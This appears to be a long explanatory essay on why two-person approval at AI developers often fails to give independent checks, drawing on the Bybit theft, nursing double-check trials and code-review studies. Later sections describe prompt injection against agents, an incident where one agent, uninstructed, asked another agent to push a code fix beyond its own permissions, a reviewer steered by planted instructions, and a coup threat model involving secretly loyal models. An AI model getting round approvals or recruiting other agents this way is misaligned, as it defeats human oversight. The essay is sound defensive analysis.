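Two checks are independent if learning that one has failed does not change the chance that the other has failed. A badge and a fingerprint are fairly close to independent. If the engineer leaves her badge in a café, her employer has no reason to think that whoever picks it up can also imitate her fingerprint. People lose badges, whereas a fingerprint reader fails because someone has made a good fake or the software accepts the wrong finger. The two checks are still not fully independent, because a thief who plans ahead might go after both.

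Suppose the security team discovers that an attacker has taken over one approver's laptop through a flaw in its operating system. The other approver has the same model of laptop, and the same IT staff install its updates, so the team should now be far more worried about that laptop too. The two approvals are not independent, even though two different people gave them and neither did anything wrong.

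Safety engineers have studied such common-cause failures for decades. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 nuclear safety study. Staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, group components that are likely to fail together, usually because they share a purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Two approvers' laptops at an AI developer would probably have all four in common.

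### Why a third approver adds so little

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over each of two named accounts in a given year. If the two events are independent, the chance of taking over both is 0.01%.

To allow for shared causes, engineers often use the beta-factor model, which Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call the de facto choice because a major safety standard, IEC 61508, includes it. The model assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components at once. If that share is a tenth, the calculation has two parts:

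- The shared cause gives the attacker both accounts with probability 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%.
- Separate attacks account for the other 0.9% on each account, so they give him both with probability 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081%.

The total chance that he has both accounts is about 0.11%, which is 11 times what it would be if the accounts were independent. If he has one account, the chance that he also has the other is about 11% instead of 1%.

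Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, which extra approvers do nothing to reduce.

| Accounts the attacker needs | Chance if independent | Chance if a tenth of compromises are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 1,000 |

A company that keeps two approvers but halves the shared causes reduces the risk to about 1 in 1,700, which is lower than it could reach by adding any number of approvers. The one-tenth share is an assumption, and the true share could be much higher for laptops that one IT team manages in the same way.

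### Fifty possible approvers

These figures assume that the attacker needs one particular approver. Many approval systems let the requester choose anyone from a group, so the attacker needs only the weakest account in it. If 50 people can approve, and the attacker has an independent 1% chance of controlling each account, the chance of controlling at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With five eligible approvers, it is about 5%.

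He also needs an account that can make the request. The table combines the two, again assuming a 1% chance for each account.

| Who can approve | Attacker holds requester and an approver, if independent | The same, if a tenth of compromises are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Any of 5 | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| Any of 50 | 0.39% | 0.43% |

Cutting the group of approvers from 50 to five removes about two-thirds of the risk in the last column. Cutting it from five to one removes much less, and work then stops whenever that one person is unavailable, which tempts staff to use emergency access for routine jobs. On these figures, about five approvers is a sensible compromise. To reduce the risk further, the company would do better to work on the shared causes than to cut more approvers.

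Sharing a login service also makes a large group of approvers less dependable than its size suggests. Fifty approvers will almost never all be on holiday at once, but none of them can approve anything when the service breaks down.

A company with 50 qualified people can still use all of them by putting five on duty each week. An attacker who controls one approver's account then has a 1 in 10 chance that it is on duty in any given week, but if he can stay hidden for ten weeks, it will be on duty in one of them. Because rotation only delays him, it is useful mainly to a company that looks for compromised accounts in the meantime. RAND's Level 3 measures include frequent checks for signs of an existing break-in.

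### Three signatures on a false transfer

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost a very large sum in February 2025 through a system that its approvers shared. It kept much of its customers' money in an offline wallet, and at least three authorized employees had to sign before any of it could move. Bybit collected their signatures through a web application from an outside supplier, Safe.

On 21 February, the signers approved what Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes as a routine transfer to a wallet connected to the internet. The page showed them the transfer they expected. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that attackers had altered the application to swap in a different request at the moment of signing. That request gave the attackers control of the wallet. The application worked normally for everyone else.

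The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion. The theft was then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. In October 2026, thieves took an estimated $6.3 billion from another exchange, Binance, according to Poireault's *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist* (2026).

The attackers did not have to corrupt any of the signers or steal their keys. Bybit (2025) said they had compromised the credentials of one developer at Safe, and that two outside firms had found no sign of a break-in to Bybit's own systems. Bybit had an interest in blaming Safe, its supplier, but the Safe Ecosystem Foundation published a statement from the wallet's team that also traced the attack to a developer's compromised machine.

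Two-factor authentication did not protect the developer's account either. According to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*, the attackers used login tokens that were already active. A cloud service issues a token after a user logs in, so that the user does not have to prove their identity again for every command. Anyone who steals the token can act as that user until it expires.

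If the three signers had each had a 1% chance of approving a false transfer, independently of the others, all three would have approved one in a million. But they all used the same page, so the actual chance was close to the chance that someone had tampered with it. A fourth signer using that page would probably have signed too.

Much larger groups can have the same weakness. Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, divided its signing key among 150 operators and required 100 of them to sign any transaction. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that an attacker still took about $12 million in a transaction signed with that key. If the attacker had an independent 1% chance of compromising each operator, the chance of compromising at least 100 would be less than 1 in 10^150. The attacker would also have had to do it within three days, because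 the key changed that often. A shared weakness is much more plausible than 100 separate break-ins, but Chainflip said only that it had found and fixed the cause and did not publish it.

### A second view of the request

An AI developer could suffer the same kind of attack. Suppose an engineer proposes raising a classifier's threshold from 0.80 to 0.81. An attacker who controls the approval page leaves 0.81 on the screen but sends 0.99 to the servers. The engineer and her colleague both read the page carefully and approve a change that nearly switches the classifier off. Similarly, the page might show a request to use model weights in a short experiment when the real request is to copy the whole file.

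The approver therefore needs to see the request through a system the attacker does not also control. She could open it on a separate device used only for approvals. Software on that device would read the actual request, display it in plain words and sign its fingerprint with a key that never leaves the device. The servers would carry out a request only if its fingerprint matched the signed one. If the page showed 0.81 and the device showed 0.99, she would know something was wrong.

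The device must display the request in a form she can understand. Rivas and colleagues say the Bybit signers approved the request without carefully checking its contents, but they also show that it was hard to read. A signing device or wallet program might have displayed the altered request only as technical fields and long strings of code. Bybit had also made a similar-looking transaction in January, so even a careful signer might have approved the altered one.

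Part of the difficulty was that the wallet could do far more than Bybit needed. Rivas and colleagues think a simpler wallet, limited to ordinary transfers, would have let the signing devices show readable requests. An AI developer can similarly have people approve a small set of fixed operations, such as "load this model on these servers". An arbitrary script is much harder to summarize accurately on a small screen.

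Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against preset rules. A comparable service at an AI developer might reject any threshold above 0.90 or any copy to an unlisted destination, even if the approvers had signed off on it. It could apply these rules without assessing the engineer's reasons, and it would be an independent check if another team ran it on other machines.

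Another defence is to compare the approval software with a trusted copy, which RAND recommends at Level 3 for all software that matters to the security of the weights. The approver's device should check the page each time she opens it. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the malicious code disappeared from Safe's servers two minutes after the theft, so a check an hour later would have found nothing.

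Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) reports nine security audits and more than 50 new measures within a month of the theft. The company also adopted a form of split-key signing and had security experts supervise the whole authorization process. Split-key signing alone would not have stopped the February attack, because the rightful signers used their keys willingly. Supervisors could have stopped it only if they had looked at the request somewhere other than the falsified page.

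### Help desks, administrators and door databases

Two approvers can have separate security keys and still depend on the same help desk. Suppose an employee who loses her key can register a new one by phoning the help desk. An attacker who can fool the staff there could call once as each approver and take over both accounts without stealing either key.

The company could require people to replace a lost key in person, in front of two members of staff, and block approvals from their account for a few days afterwards. The real owner would then have time to notice that her old key had stopped working.

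RAND goes much further at Level 5, allowing no recovery route for keys that protect the weights. This removes the help desk as a target, but if staff lose such a key, the data it protects is permanently lost. A developer could lose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. To prevent that, it would need several copies under different keys, and it would have to protect each copy.

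Administrators are a more direct risk. An administrator who can edit the list of approvers can add a second account that he controls, use it to approve his own request and then remove it. The log would show two names even though one person acted alone. Changes to the list should therefore also require two people, at least one from outside the administrator's team. At Level 4, RAND would also protect monitoring logs in hardware, for example by sending them over a one-way link to a separate network, so that the administrator could not alter them afterwards.

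RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass multi-party approval of security-related code, and lists three ways someone might: using a "force submit" feature in the software, opening the files directly instead of through the normal tools, or exploiting a flaw in the approval system. Requiring more approvers would not prevent any of these.

The data-centre door has a similar weakness if the system keeps badge numbers and face templates in one database. An intruder who can edit that database can, like a dishonest worker in the badge office, store his own face under the engineer's name and register a blank badge to match. Keeping the records in two systems with different administrators would force him to break into both. Whether the two factors are independent therefore depends on how the company stores its records, which nobody can see by looking at the badge and face readers.

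### RAND's test for separate layers

RAND offers a stricter way to judge independence than multiplying probabilities. It asks companies to maintain "independent security layers". A layer counts only if the security team believes it would hold after an attacker had completely undermined all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, RAND considers the whole system's security to have failed, even if another layer would have stopped the attacker.

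The number of layers rises with the attacker's abilities.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

Two approvers who share a login service would not count as two layers, because testers who start with control of that service have both approvals. An approval rule and a limit on outgoing data are more likely to count. To test the limit, the company would give the testers approved access to the weights and see whether they could get the file out. To test the approval rule, it would remove the limit, give them one employee's account and see whether they could reach the weights without an honest colleague's agreement.

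Under RAND's test, a system fails the review if any of its layers fails, even though a thief would have to defeat them all. If each layer has a 5% chance of failing, a system with two layers fails the review about 10% of the time, and one with eight fails about 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). This strictness makes sense because the extra layers are meant to stop attackers who have a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. A layer that has already failed can't provide cover when another one breaks unexpectedly.

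The numbers two, four and eight are judgements. RAND based its benchmarks mainly on interviews with about 30 experts. Some thought the Level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Testing each layer alone is easier to defend than the exact numbers.

RAND applies similar thinking to buildings. At Level 4, guards and digital systems must together ensure that no single person, or even two people together, can reach the machines holding the weights without further approval.

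### The cost of keeping things separate

Separation conflicts with some standard security advice. Even at Level 1, RAND recommends single sign-on, in which employees use one login service for everything, because it leaves attackers fewer ways in. RAND also warns companies with modest security budgets against building their own tools, because these are more likely to add flaws than remove them. A small developer that wrote a second login system just for approvers might make its two approvers independent but easier to attack.

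A safer compromise is to keep the shared login for ordinary work and add a separate approval key on a dedicated device. The servers can check the key's signature themselves, so an attacker who controlled only the login service could not forge an approval. The main drawback is the extra staff time. If the device adds two minutes to each request, 60 requests a day take two more hours. Buying different makes of device for requesters and approvers would reduce shared flaws further, but the IT team would have to keep two sets of software up to date and might do it less well.

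Separate administrators are expensive for a different reason. The company needs enough skilled people to run the approval system and the systems it protects without giving anyone control of both, including at night and during holidays. This may be impossible at a start-up with three administrators. An outside firm could run one of the systems, but as Bybit found, the company then depends on that firm's security.

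RAND's Level 4 includes a cheaper safeguard, which is a waiting period. For changes to the code that controls access to the weights, RAND suggests waiting at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls several employees' devices cannot propose and approve a change overnight. The delay works even if the attacker holds both accounts, provided that other staff see the proposal before the wait ends. An alert should therefore reach them by a route the attacker does not control, such as a message to the phones of a team that uses a different login.

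Few developers could do all of this for every request. Full separation makes most sense for rare actions that could do the most damage, such as copying a complete set of weights, switching off a classifier or changing the list of approvers. A researcher running a routine experiment through a restricted tool could still use the ordinary approval page to ask one of five colleagues.

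## Whether a second person really checks

Even if a developer gives its two approvers separate devices, keys and administrators, both approvals can still fail together. A badge reader checks the thousandth badge of the day the same way as the first, but a colleague may approve a request without reading it, give in because the requester outranks him, or agree to help her steal. The fourth premise holds only if the second person also forms his own judgement.

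### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals provide the most evidence on whether a second person really checks, because many have for decades required two nurses to check certain medicines. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the patient's chart without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second nurse what answer to expect, and the second nurse confirms it.

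Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a study in which her team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital's policy required an independent check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses did one for 36 (1%). They did a primed check for 92.5% and an incomplete check, or none, for the rest.

The second checks made no measurable difference. Where the policy required a second check, the observers counted 72 errors per 100 doses that nurses had double-checked and 71 per 100 that they had not. They counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, so many of the errors were minor. This is good evidence against primed checks, but we can conclude almost nothing from it about independent checks, because the 36 cases were too few to analyse.

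For another 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask a colleague for a second check, and did so about a quarter of the time. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses with a second check and 37 without. A check may work better when somebody has a doubt, though nurses who ask for help may also differ from those who don't.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on watching and interviewing staff on children's wards, calls primed checks "performative at best" and says they arose to satisfy a rule that two nurses must sign. One nurse, asked about a dose that had not changed for three shifts, said "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An approver who has agreed to the same researcher's request for model weights every week since January is in much the same position.

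### What pairs catch when they check separately

Westbrook and other researchers then ran a randomized trial of independent checks, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026). They put 82 nurses, in pairs, through two-hour simulations with planted errors in the medicines and 640 chances to catch one. Each pair used both single checking and independent double checking, in random order.

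The trial provides data to test the fourth premise. A nurse working alone missed 33.7% of the errors. If two nurses missed errors independently, a pair would miss 33.7% of 33.7%, or 11.4%, and catch the other 88.6%. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for each group, assuming that both members of a pair are as good as a nurse working alone.

| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught by an independent pair | Expected if their misses were independent |
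|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Experienced nurses came close to the independent figure. Less experienced nurses gained nothing from working in pairs, and the apparent fall from 73% to 67% could be chance. The researchers blame social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair. (Westbrook's commentary says nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs. That figure seems to describe each nurse's own performance, since the pairs together caught more.)

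A second check can weaken the first one, because an engineer who knows that a colleague will review her change may test it less thoroughly. Installing a camera next to a badge reader, by contrast, does not make the reader less accurate.

Even the gain for experienced staff may disappear in a working hospital. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, studied a unit that stopped requiring independent checks for most high-risk medicines. Error rates and harm to patients did not change. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don’t Do It Again* (2024), the data covered 37,968 doses over 40 months. The study counted only errors that staff reported, so it would have missed any that nobody noticed.

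Patient Safety Solutions suggests that computers now do most of the dose calculations and barcode scanners catch many wrong medicines, which leaves fewer errors for a second nurse to find. Under the old system, nurses also took 7.5 minutes on average to find a colleague, and their computer stayed locked until the colleague signed.

Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices defends double checks in *Independent double checks*, but only if hospitals use them selectively and nurses do them properly. Both positions count against requiring a second person to check everything.

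Nurses check medicines all day, while an AI developer may copy a full set of weights only a few times a year, so the developer's second person is probably more likely to check properly each time. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses reported checking more consistently when a medicine seemed dangerous or a calculation was hard.

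However, high stakes do not make a second check reliable if everyone is in a hurry. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers saw 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the pair checked the step that contained the error and missed it. An approver who gets a call from an engineer during an outage at 3 a.m. may do no better.

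The hospital evidence also concerns honest mistakes. A nurse who has drawn up the wrong dose isn't trying to hide it, but a dishonest engineer will write her request to look routine. Hospital catch rates therefore probably overstate how often a second person would catch an insider.

### Two people and a bribe

Companies and governments often recommend a two-person rule, which they call the four-eyes principle, to guard against corruption. The usual argument is that two people are harder to bribe than one. Suppose, for illustration, that each person would accept a bribe 30% of the time. If they decided independently, a bribe that needed both of them to accept would succeed only 9% of the time.

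Economists test this with games played for money, in which one player can offer another, who acts as an official, a payment in return for a favour. Schickora, in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had officials decide in teams and found that corruption increased. He also found that the wish to make money dominated the messages they exchanged. In terms of the invented figures, a team would have accepted more than 30% of the time, not 9%. The two players discussed the bribe instead of deciding separately, and the discussion made it more attractive.

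*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the other side, so that two people had to decide whether to offer a bribe. Adding the second person made no difference when the game was played once, but reduced bribes when it was repeated. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts three laboratory experiments on the principle. This one found some reduction, and the other two found an increase.

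Three experiments with conflicting results are weak evidence about how often colleagues collude. The players also risked much less than an employee who could lose a career or go to prison for helping to steal model weights. Both partners in these games gained from the corrupt deal. At an AI developer, they would be more like two members of a product team whose bonuses both depend on a launch than like an engineer and a security specialist with nothing to gain from the launch.

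The difference between one round and several is a problem for rare approvals. Two people who expect to work together again each have a reason to care what the other thinks of them. A pair who meet once, to approve the only transfer of weights that year, may be closer to the single round, in which the second person made no difference. Rotating approvers breaks up corrupt pairs, as NIST intends, but it also makes each pairing more like a single round. A company can offset this by having the same security team review all the approvals afterwards, so that each approver still has a reputation to protect.

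### What code reviewers notice

Software review is closer to an AI developer's daily work, because engineers change classifiers, access rules and approval systems by editing code. *SeRe* (2026), a paper on security-related code review, summarizes several studies of what reviewers notice. In one, Di Biase and colleagues found that only 1% of reviewers' comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, were about security. Many of the changes may have raised no security problem, so the figure does not show that reviewers missed any.

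Reviewers seem to notice untidy code more readily than dangerous code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) cites an earlier study by Mäntylä and Lassenius in which 77% of the issues reviewers found concerned how easy the code was to maintain, and only 23% concerned whether it did the right thing. A colleague could read a change closely, ask the engineer to explain a confusing function, and still approve a line that switches off a monitoring rule.

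Adding reviewers may not help much. According to *SeRe*, Thompson and Wagner analysed 3,126 open-source projects and found fewer vulnerabilities where reviews were thorough, while the number of reviewers had little effect. Thorough reviews may not be the reason, since well-run projects may also have careful programmers. But the result fits the trial with nurses, where what the second person did mattered more than having a second person.

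Some flaws are also easier to see than others. Yu and colleagues, whom *SeRe* also cites, found that reviewers often flagged bugs caused by two operations running in the wrong order but often missed SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker slip database commands into a web form. Paul and colleagues found that reviewers' experience and the complexity of a change affected whether they spotted a security defect, and warned about changes that serve several purposes at once. An engineer who wanted to weaken a classifier could hide the new threshold in a 40-file cleanup. Approval software should therefore reject any change that alters a safety setting along with anything else.

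Automatic scanners can point reviewers to suspicious code. Charoenwet and colleagues found more vulnerabilities when they combined several scanners, but 76% of the warnings were irrelevant, so a reviewer would have to read about four warnings to find a relevant one.

These studies apply well to an engineer's honest mistake in a settings file but less well to sabotage, because most of the flaws they covered were probably accidental. The figures also don't give the chance that a reviewer would catch one particular dangerous change, which a developer would have to measure for itself.

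### When the requester is the boss

An approver may see the problem and approve the request anyway. In the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones and sometimes struggled to find a colleague they felt able to approach. New graduates were less likely to double-check when senior nurses skipped the checks.

To stop a bad request, an approver has to notice that it is bad and then refuse it. Suppose, using invented figures, that he notices 80% of bad requests, and that when he notices one he would refuse a colleague of his own rank 90% of the time but his manager only 30%. He would stop 72% of bad requests from the colleague (0.8 × 0.9) and 24% from the manager (0.8 × 0.3). If the company trained him to notice every bad request, he would still stop only 30% of bad requests from his manager.

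The remedy is to choose an approver over whom the requester has no power. If a research director wants a copy of the weights, the approver could come from the security team. She could still press for a quick answer, but she couldn't punish the approver for refusing. The approver also needs a manager who will support a refusal. If the head of security treats every delay as a failure, the approver will still be under pressure to say yes.

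Separate reporting lines eventually meet at the chief executive. If five people can approve a change and all of them ultimately report to her, a single instruction from her can reach all five. Adding a sixth person who also reports to her would not fix this.

### An order from the chief executive

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the extreme version of this problem, in which a leader could use highly capable AI systems to seize control of a country. She could have a model trained with a "secret loyalty", so that it serves her while appearing to serve everyone and passes that loyalty on to the models it helps to build. She could also use private access to a model without safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider senior executives the most significant threat, since they may already have the necessary permissions or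 be able to demand them.

They propose several measures that would stop a leader from altering or using such models alone:

- Developers could require permission from several people for access to models without safeguards, or provide it only through an interface that logs what each person does.
- Different teams would control different stages of development, even after AI systems can do most of the work.
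- Several people would review all the code used to develop a model. The authors recognize that two people could conspire.
- Staff would record a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training, keep copies in several safe places and regularly check that it still matched.
- Projects that use a lot of computing power could need approval from more people.

The fingerprint is easy to compute and would reveal any change to the finished weights. But if someone had introduced a secret loyalty during training, the fingerprint would match the compromised model and the check would pass. Preventing such a loyalty depends on the reviewers and the separate teams.

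A chief executive who wants to break these rules could abolish them first. She could say that approvals are slowing the company down, exempt her own account, or replace a head of security who objects. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of its measures, and that an executive could demand unmonitored access, citing, for example, productivity or legal liability.

Forethought replies that a leader cannot remove every measure alone. Government oversight and some contract terms are outside her control. She would also find it harder to scrap a rule that staff understand and that takes little of their time. And she may never think seriously about seizing power unless she sees a clear opportunity, so rules that remove the opportunity early could prevent the attempt.

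The part about outside control is the most convincing, because it does not rely on the leader's restraint. A developer could apply it to its own approval system by automatically notifying the board, and perhaps an outside auditor, of any change to the rule or the list of approvers. The change would take effect only after a waiting period. The chief executive could still win the argument, but the directors would hear about the change in time to act. The notice and delay would offer little protection if she has chosen directors who never disagree with her.

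Most orders from a chief executive will be legitimate. She may have good evidence that a classifier is too strict, and deciding how strict it should be is part of her job. A two-person rule can require her order to follow the same route as anyone else's, with the test results attached, and send any disagreement to a board committee so that a security engineer doesn't have a permanent veto over company strategy. Anthropic's recommendation to restrict everyone, including the chief executive, would need an arrangement like this.

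### What a weak check still does

Even a second approver who rarely catches anything can make a theft riskier. A dishonest engineer who could otherwise act in private has to describe a plausible purpose to someone who may remember it, and leave a record with her name on it. If she lies about the purpose, she also gives investigators a false statement to check. In the Google case, the colleague who allegedly scanned Ding's badge did not hinder him, but did tell the company who had asked for the scans.

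If the engineer does not think she can deceive the approver, she has to recruit him. Suppose 1 in 100 colleagues would help her, and half of the others, or 49.5 in 100, would report her if she asked. If she keeps asking colleagues until one helps or reports her, her chance of finding help first is 1 ÷ (1 + 49.5), or about 2%.

She would choose whom to ask, and if she knows her colleagues well enough to pick people of whom 1 in 5 would help, the chance rises to 20 ÷ (20 + 40), or one in three. Those odds are still a serious deterrent for someone with a good job to lose, but less of one for a spy who plans to leave the country the next day or for someone under threat.

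A weak check is less useful against honest mistakes than against deliberate misuse. A witness does not deter a careless person, because she does not know that she is doing anything wrong, and sharing responsibility may make her more careless, an effect known as social loafing. A company that adds a second approver mainly to deter insiders should still hold the requester fully responsible for testing her own change.

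### Getting an approver to look

The hospital evidence suggests that approvers should get few requests. ISMP Canada, which Patient Safety Solutions quotes, warns that too many mandatory double checks may cause "checking fatigue". If a developer's approvers receive 60 requests a day and need ten minutes to examine each one properly, they have ten hours of work and will be tempted to do it in one. If software settles the routine requests under fixed rules and passes on the other six, they can examine those properly in an hour. Keeping the number low will become harder as AI systems write more of the changes.

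Each request should come with a written reason, but an approver who reads it before checking the change learns what he is supposed to find, as the second nurse does from the first in a primed check. The approval software could show him the change and the test results first, and ask him to write down what he expects the change to do before he sees the engineer's reason. If she says that a new threshold will help chemistry students and he has written that it will triple the harmful answers, they can discuss why their predictions differ.

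Approvers should come from another reporting line, and the trial with nurses suggests they should be experienced. The company also has to give them time for the work. In the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, nurses were less likely to double-check when they were interrupted, had heavy workloads or had no colleague available, so people are more likely to skip approvals that are added to an already full job.

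A developer can check whether its approvers are paying attention by sending them occasional test requests. Researchers test code reviewers the same way. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, they planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to logic errors, in 12 programs. A security team could submit a request to copy weights to an unlisted destination, or a settings change whose summary leaves out the most important line. The system would have to block these test actions even if someone approved them.

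Without tests, an approver who handles 20 requests a month will see a bad one only about every four years if 1 in 1,000 is bad. If the company sends each of five approvers one bad request a month as a test, it will have 60 results a year. If they catch 45 of the 60, the company can estimate that they catch about 75% of such requests, give or take 11 percentage points. It can then see whether a new form or a lighter workload improves the figure.

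Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. They should report every suspicious request in the same way, because an approver who assumes that a strange request is probably a test could ignore a real attack. Approvers also need to refuse the bad requests they notice, even when those requests come from senior people, so some tests should come from the accounts of senior people who have agreed to take part. Approvers who refuse a false request from a new engineer but accept the same one from the chief executive are deferring to rank.

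## When the requester or the approver is an AI system

A two-person rule assumes that people make and approve the requests, which is often no longer true at leading AI developers. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's Claude models write about 80% of the code it adopts. An engineer can describe a change in a sentence and leave the rest to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Other agents may then review the result. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues also plans for AI models that conduct research experiments themselves. If two parties must agree before a job loads the weights, they could now be an engineer and a program, or two programs.

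### Keys without a body

An engineer at the data-centre door can show a badge and her face, but an AI agent has to identify itself with something it holds, usually an API key or a login token. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on identity for AI agents, warns that fixed API keys and ordinary tokens do not prove identity, because anyone who gets a copy can use them. People often leave them in plain text in configuration files and logs.

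Storing a second key in the same file as the first would add little security, just as a second password would. A better method is for the agent's software to sign each request with a private key, as a badge with a cryptographic key does, so that a stolen token is useless without the key. The company can also issue short-lived credentials only to a program running on a particular machine. This ties the credentials to the machine, roughly as a biometric check ties access to a person's body.

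Even a perfect key shows only which program sent a request. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, such as one to send a folder to an outside address. An agent that reads the page may follow the instruction, and its key stays valid throughout. Dual authentication does not stop this, just as it does not stop an attacker who has fully taken over an account.

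Many agents have no identity of their own. If one runs on an engineer's laptop under her login, the log records that she asked for the weights, even if the agent made the request while she was away. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system operating it. An approver could then see that a request came from the engineer's testing agent, and the company could cancel the agent's access without locking her out.

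The detailed guidance is unfinished. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, ask how to link an agent's identity to a person's and how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action. They do not discuss whether an agent can be one of two approvers. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI.)

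### Counting the people behind the agents

The Copilot agent on GitHub, the code-sharing site, can write a pull request, a proposed code change that others review before it joins the main code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if a project requires approvals, a user who reviews Copilot's work on a task cannot supply one of them, so another reviewer must approve it.

The rule makes sense because the user gives the agent its instructions. If her approval counted, she could tell Copilot to weaken a classifier, approve the result and satisfy a two-person rule alone. She could do the same by writing the change herself and having her agent approve it. A person and that person's agent should therefore count as one person.

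The table applies this to other combinations.

| Who makes the change | Who approves it | People who have agreed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Colleague | Two |
| Engineer's agent, on her instructions | The same engineer | One |
| Engineer | Her own agent | One |
| Engineer's agent, on her instructions | Colleague | Two, if she has read the change |
| Engineer | Security team's AI reviewer | One |
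| Agent, without instructions | Security team's AI reviewer | None |

The security team's AI reviewer is a better check than the engineer's own agent, because the engineer does not control the reviewer's instructions. But no person on the security team has considered her particular change.

Anthropic has had an incident like the one in the last row. One of its agents investigates faults and can read logs, write documents and post messages, but it cannot change the running software. After a model upgrade, the agent messaged another Claude agent, which could write code, and asked it to push a fix. Nobody had told the first agent to do this. The change reached a human reviewer, who stopped it.

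Anthropic had separated the duties by giving the two agents different permissions, but the first could still try to get the second to act for it. Clinton concluded that limits on an agent must also cover which other agents it can reach. Anthropic now treats agents as a new type of insider threat and raises alerts when they misbehave. Thiergart and colleagues also class misaligned or compromised models as insider threats, though their first version sets no measures specifically for such models.

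Approval rules for weights will also have to address AI requesters and approvers. In 2025, Anthropic described its two-party control as applying to "any employee" who needs access. That wording leaves open whether an AI agent may request access, and who would count as the first party if it did.

### From comments to approvals

In the same 2025 account, Anthropic said it used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. Claude also helped re-check minor updates to changes that reviewers had already approved. When Anthropic released a review tool to customers, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said that approval was "still a human call".

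According to Clinton, Anthropic also sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or "truly critical" code. AI reviewers can approve changes to the rest. The company logs their reasons, and people check a sample of the approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones. Some entire codebases still require human approval. Clinton does not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include classifier thresholds or the software that grants access to weights.

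GitHub gave its customers a similar option in September 2026. Copilot can submit an approval that counts towards the number a project requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. If a company turns it on for every file and requires only one approval, an engineer can get her own change into the main code without any colleague seeing it.

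A dishonest engineer might also be able to influence the reviewer. According to GitHub, Copilot reads its review instructions from the version of the project that includes the proposed change, which lets developers test new instructions before adopting them. The engineer could raise a classifier's threshold and, in the same proposal, add an instruction to treat high thresholds as intentional. A company can guard against this by requiring a human to approve changes to both the safety settings and the instruction files. GitHub's guide does not say whether Copilot may approve a change it wrote.

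### What an AI reviewer does well

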